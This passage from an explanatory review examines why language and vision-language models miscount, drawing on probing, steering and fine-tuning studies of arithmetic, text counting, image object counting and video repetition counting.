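The comparison has limits. The successful runs saw the same problems but received more information about each, either as written steps or as running totals. The researchers didn't test whether standard training would have succeeded with many more problems, and 80,800 problems cover only about a thousandth of all possible pairs of four-digit numbers. They say larger models don't solve the problem, but they cite a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95%. So the experiment shows that neither more layers nor more problems were necessary, but it doesn't rule out that scale could help.

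*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication is hard because the digits are written in a row. If the products of digit pairs are laid out in a grid, each step needs only neighbouring values, and a model with 321 parameters can multiply. This is a different explanation of why the task is hard, but standard training still missed a solution that the transformer could represent.

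Changing the training method can also help larger language models learn more from the same arithmetic data. *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026) added a term to the training loss that pushed the hidden states of numbers into a regular geometric pattern. The term applied only to numbers in web text, not to the arithmetic problems, which made up 2% of the data. Addition accuracy, averaged over training, rose by 13.0 points in a model with 53 million parameters and by 43.5 points in one with 190 million. The gains came from better representations of the inputs, and imposing such a pattern for the sum at the position that predicts the answer gave an accuracy of 31.9% instead of 63.9%.

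Examples of counting, like examples of multiplication, can give the answer without the steps. A sentence such as "the basket held eleven apples" gives at most a final total, so it doesn't train a model to keep a running count. Chang and Bisk instead trained networks to give the count at every item, and transformers with suitable position information counted almost perfectly within the trained range. This suggests that training on running counts could also help a model that has to give only the total.

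### Why better training doesn't locate the fault

Fine-tuning on counting examples can repair counting, as Garcia's updates to Qwen3-8B did, but we can't tell from accuracy alone what the updates repaired. An update spread over 36 layers could make the internal count more precise, align it with the digit rows, or weaken a push towards another number in the late layers.

If fine-tuning fixes a model's counting, that does not show whether the original training data had too few counting examples or made counting hard to learn from the examples it had. Fine-tuning adds counting examples, but it also makes every example reward counting rather than predicting a date or a price. A few hundred steps of such training may work where the same examples, scattered through billions of words, would have had little effect.

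The training account is also compatible with the readout account, because a shortage of counting examples could leave the digit rows misaligned, as Garcia argues after training those rows on counting and on arithmetic. Research on facts makes such an effect more plausible. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that OLMo models represented a relation more linearly when the two parts of its facts, such as a country and its largest city, occurred together more often in the training text, with a correlation of 0.82. Nobody has yet shown a similar effect for counts.

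Depth and training can combine in a similar way. A network could have too few layers for long lists only because training led it to count item by item instead of averaging over the whole list.

Comparing models whose training text contained different amounts of counting would test Garcia's explanation, and could also separate the three training claims. In some versions of the text, researchers could make 11 more common than 12 without changing the number of counting examples. If frequency drives the errors, a model trained on that text should start to answer "11" for twelve items. If scarcity is the problem, accuracy should rise with the number of lists that come with totals. If neither change has its predicted effect but adding a training target for the running count improves accuracy, the problem is the solution that gradient descent finds. Probes and interventions at regular points during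 training would then show whether the model's internal count improved or only its effect on the answer.

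## Counting objects in images and repetitions in video

To count the birds in a photograph, a model first has to find them and work out where one ends and the next begins, whereas a written list reaches a language model already divided into tokens. Mistakes in this step can make the count wrong before there is any total to read out.

### From pixels to a number

A vision-language model joins an image network, called the vision encoder, to a language model. Software first cuts the image into small squares called patches. A 512 by 512 pixel image cut into patches 16 pixels wide gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, and a small connecting network converts the vectors to the size of the language model's hidden states. The language model processes them alongside the tokens of the question and answers through its usual output layer. For video, the patches come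 from a sample of frames.

One bird may cover six patches, and one patch may contain parts of two birds. Commas help a model keep a running count in a list, as the CountScope experiments showed, but nothing similar separates the birds. A correct answer takes four steps:

- *Seeing.* The patch vectors must contain some trace of every object.
- *Separating.* The model must group these traces into distinct objects and decide which of them the question covers.
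- *Adding up.* It must combine them into a total.
- *Reporting.* The output layer must give the highest score to the number for that total.

The readout account concerns only the last step. The first two steps may cause errors, because most encoders learn from images paired with captions. *CountVideoBench* (2026) argues that these pairs teach almost nothing about number, so the encoder's vectors represent quantity poorly even for a single frame.

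*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found otherwise for Qwen3-VL. A linear probe estimated the density of objects at each patch, and the sum of its estimates was off by less than 0.1 on average, while the model's own answers quickly got worse beyond four objects. This is good evidence that the encoder represents the objects, but the researchers added up the estimates themselves, so it doesn't show that the model represented the total. Probes that scored above 99% in the first 40 layers of the language model are better evidence that it did.

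### Scenes with one to nine objects

*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* tested the readout account under easy conditions. Each image showed one to nine shapes on a white background, with no overlaps. There were four sets of 1,170 images, which differed in whether colours and shapes varied. The researchers tested two InternVL2 models and two Qwen3-VL models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy on the drawings ranged from 24% to 92%.

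They then trained several kinds of probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Besides a classifier and a scalar probe, which rounds a single weighted sum, they used a circular probe. It treats two weighted sums as a point on a plane and reads the count from the point's angle:

count = (10 / 2π) × angle of (w₁ · h, w₂ · h)

Each count takes up 36° of the circle, as in the layout described earlier. The scalar probe didn't recover the count reliably, especially in late layers. The other probes scored above 80%, and nearly 100% on the largest Qwen model.

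Two arrangements could explain why the scalar probe fails even though the count is present. The counts may lie on a circle or a similar curve, so a single weighted sum can't recover them. Or each count may have its own direction, but with a stronger signal in some images than in others. A scalar probe that outputs 6 at full strength would output 4.8 at 80% strength, which rounds to 5. Shrinking the whole signal doesn't change the angle or the classifier's ranking, so the other probes would still output 6.

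The researchers also trained probes to predict the model's own answer and compared their directions with those of the true-count probes. The two sets of directions were nearly at right angles for the circular probes and for small neural networks used as probes. The true count also became readable in earlier layers than the answer did. The researchers conclude that the network holds the right count but draws its answer from elsewhere.

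Like Garcia's cosines, this comparison needs a baseline, because even two probes trained on the same labels might overlap little. For the largest Qwen model, the labels were mostly the same because it answered correctly on 67% to 92% of the drawings.

Steering provides more direct evidence, though only from the smallest model, InternVL2-1B. The researchers took the classifier's weights for the true count, subtracted its weights for the model's answer, and pushed the hidden state in the resulting direction. On drawings with mixed colours and shapes, accuracy rose from about 27% to 46%. Random pushes of the same size didn't raise accuracy, and large ones lowered it. Pushing the hidden state in these directions can therefore change the answer. However, the researchers needed the correct answer to choose the direction, and a push that simply favours one number would raise accuracy even if the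 model had never counted correctly. Steering towards a randomly chosen wrong count would show how much of the effect comes from favouring a number in this way.

A practical repair avoids this problem. The researchers trained an error detector on the hidden states, and when it flagged an answer, they showed the model that answer, told it "That's definitely wrong" and asked again. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points on average and by up to 15.6 points, from 34.6% to 50.2% for InternVL2-4B on one dataset. But asking again every time gave 50.9% in that case, and did slightly better than the detector in 7 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. The detector was most useful for InternVL2-1B, where asking again about every image often lowered accuracy. These gains don't show that the model knew the right count, since there were only nine possible answers and being told that one was wrong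 ruled it out.

The researchers themselves warn that a detector trained on the vision encoder can score well just by recognising busy scenes, because models make more mistakes on images with many objects. Such a detector needs no information about whether a particular answer is wrong. The same shortcut could help a detector trained on the language model's hidden states. Testing detectors on images that all contain the same number of objects, say seven, would remove this shortcut.

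### Repetitions in video

Besides its artificial clips, RepProbe contains 32,233 real ones, which Khoshnoodi and Bargal cut from exercise videos so that each shows a whole number of repetitions, from 1 to 20. For the two best general-purpose models, they compared the model's answer with that of a 20-way classifier trained on the model's final hidden state.

| Model and clips | Answer within one | Probe within one | Answer's average error | Probe's average error |
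|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B, real | 37.9% | 50.3% | 3.91 | 2.49 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, real | 24.2% | 44.7% | 7.88 | 3.05 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B, artificial | 16.1% | 91.4% | 7.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, artificial | 17.5% | 92.5% | 7.77 | 0.59 |

On real clips with 14 to 20 repetitions, Cosmos's answers were within one of the true count 19.4% of the time, compared with 45.6% for its probe's predictions. For 7 to 13 repetitions, the answers did as well as the probe. After the researchers removed the effect of clip duration, the probe's predictions still correlated with the true count at 0.71, compared with 0.33 for the answers, so the probe wasn't relying on duration alone. On real video, the final state therefore holds a rough count that the answers only partly reflect. But the probe gave the exact count only about a quarter of the time, so a better output layer of this kind would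 still usually be wrong.

Sparse sampling weakens the seemingly much stronger evidence that the artificial clips provide for a readout failure. The models receive about 16 frames from each four-second clip, so a clip with twenty repetitions has less than one frame per repetition. Frames this far apart can make a fast cycle look slow, as sometimes happens with wheels on film. A probe trained on such clips could learn which pattern of frames goes with each speed, even if the model never represented the separate cycles. The models' answers barely depended on the count. Both models performed almost exactly as if they had always answered "3", which would give an average error of 7.80 and be within one of the correct count 15% of the time.

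Sparse frame sampling explains much of the error at high repetition counts, but not all of it. When Khoshnoodi and Bargal tested the model Cosmos on real clips with twenty repetitions, its average error was 14.00 with one frame per repetition and 4.57 with eight. Even with eight frames per repetition, the error was higher for twenty repetitions than for five, where it was 2.47.

The researchers also checked whether the models favored particular answers. Two-digit numbers can take several tokens, so they compared the scores of the single-token words "one" to "twenty". Whatever the true count, "fifteen" usually scored highest in Qwen3-VL and "eighteen" in Cosmos. This fits the late biases seen in text models, but the prompt asked for an integer, so the ranking of number words may not match the ranking of the digits the models wrote.

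The models tended to give a number more often if its word is more common in text (r = 0.41). But this correlation leaves about 83% of the variation unexplained, and with only twenty numbers, one this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Word frequency therefore explains at most a small part of the pattern, and "fifteen" and "eighteen" are not the most common number words.

### Counting the wrong things

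A model can also count accurately but include the wrong objects. In *DecoyCount*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,586 images that each suggest a particular wrong answer. In one, six bottles sit in packaging printed with "24". In others, a mirror doubles the objects, or the objects come in groups that a model might count instead. The researchers asked each question twice, once neutrally and once with a cue that named the trap without giving the answer, such as "Do not count mirrored objects."

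Cues that named the trap raised the accuracy of all six models, by 12.1 to 22.1 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra gained the most, improving from 43.1% to 65.2%. Depending on the model, the cues corrected 291 to 417 wrong answers and made 59 to 126 correct answers wrong. Telling two of the models to count carefully, or warning them about a different trap, produced at most a fifth of the gain. The models could evidently count many of these objects once the cue made clear which ones to include.

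Some of these errors may reflect a different interpretation of the question. Changing "are there" to "are visible" raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy from 32.9% to 39.6%, and a person might also wonder whether a reflected apple counts. However, putting the question into a realistic scenario where only physical objects would be useful didn't consistently raise accuracy. The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only images that three other models had all miscounted.

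Cues that named the trap added only 1.7 points on average for dense or irregular groups that invite an estimate. In these images, 21.5% of the wrong answers matched a planted number, compared with 81.4% for printed numerals. These errors seem to come from the counting itself rather than from confusion about what to count.

### Crowded and overlapping objects

In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) studied such failures with questions about 85 realistic images, such as how many loops are in a tangle of rope. Three people averaged 96.1%, and the best model tested, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, though stronger models have since come out. On the eight counting tasks, the models undercounted by more as the true count grew. The researchers suggest that models stop before they have covered the whole image, or merge neighbouring objects before counting starts.

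Undercounting doesn't establish either explanation, because text models do it too. Llama 3.1-70B's wrong answers for word lists were nearly always too low, although every word was plainly there. A better clue comes from a test in which GPT-5.5 could write image-processing code. To count the enclosed regions in a network of lines, the program used a standard formula:

regions = lines − junctions + 1

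The image had 77 lines and 68 junctions, so the answer was 10. The program mistook parts of a cobblestone texture for the network and found 67 lines and 56 junctions, which gave 12. The arithmetic was correct, so the error came entirely from finding and separating the parts. The agent also looked at the program's marked-up image and didn't notice the mistake.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found that most errors newer models make on easy questions are also visual. They gave 18 models 544 questions about text and images, and attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, including 23% to miscounted objects. A language model assigned these causes from the image and the reply, and a second one agreed in 84% of cases. But neither saw the hidden states, so "perception" here covers any miscounted picture, even if the network had formed the right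 count. More specific evidence of a visual problem is that 16% of the failures involved objects that were partly hidden, overlapping or drawn over.

Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into sets of four variants and measured how often a model would get a whole set right in 16 tries, four per variant. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased this from 55.1% to 97.5% for mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% for vision. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, raising GPT-5.5's effort from none to the maximum cost nearly a hundred times as much and improved accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6%. If these failures came mainly from too few sequential steps, reasoning should have helped more. The encoder processes the image only once, so later steps can attend to its vectors again but can't recover details it left out.

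A model's written reasoning can describe things that aren't in the image. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, asked several models how many rings in a picture matched the colour of a marked one. The correct answer was 106, and the models' replies ranged from 16 to 171. In some of their written reasoning, the models counted the rings region by region at imagined coordinates. Counting was the weakest of the 21 abilities in the benchmark, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 27.5% of the counting questions within three tries. Su and colleagues caution that a wrong answer could come from misreading the question or from faulty reasoning, even though people had solved every item.

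Reasoning does help with some images. In *DecoyCount*, turning it on raised a Qwen3.8 model's score from 12.7% to 27.2% with neutral questions and from 21.6% to 48.0% with cues. Reasoning seems most useful when the objects are visible and the model has to decide which ones to count.

### What carries over from text

In images, the readout explanation works best for small numbers of clearly separate objects. Probes find the exact count of such objects in models that often answer wrongly. In *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025) traced the errors of seven models to the step from the last hidden state to the answer. Training only the output layer raised accuracy by up to 21%. As with Garcia's repair of the digit rows, the gain alone doesn't show why the new weights work better.

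In other cases, a better output layer would not be enough. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) reports that models can attend to the objects and still fail to count them, and that strengthening this attention improved accuracy. That intervention changes the information used for counting rather than how the model reports the count. When objects overlap or frames skip a repetition, the input itself lacks some of that information. A model that answers "24" for six bottles may be correctly reporting a number it read on the box.

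Probing the models on *DecoyCount* images could separate these cases. If a probe can read "6" from the hidden state when the model answers "24", the model has computed the right count but output a different number. If "6" becomes readable only after the cue, the model had not counted the bottles until then.
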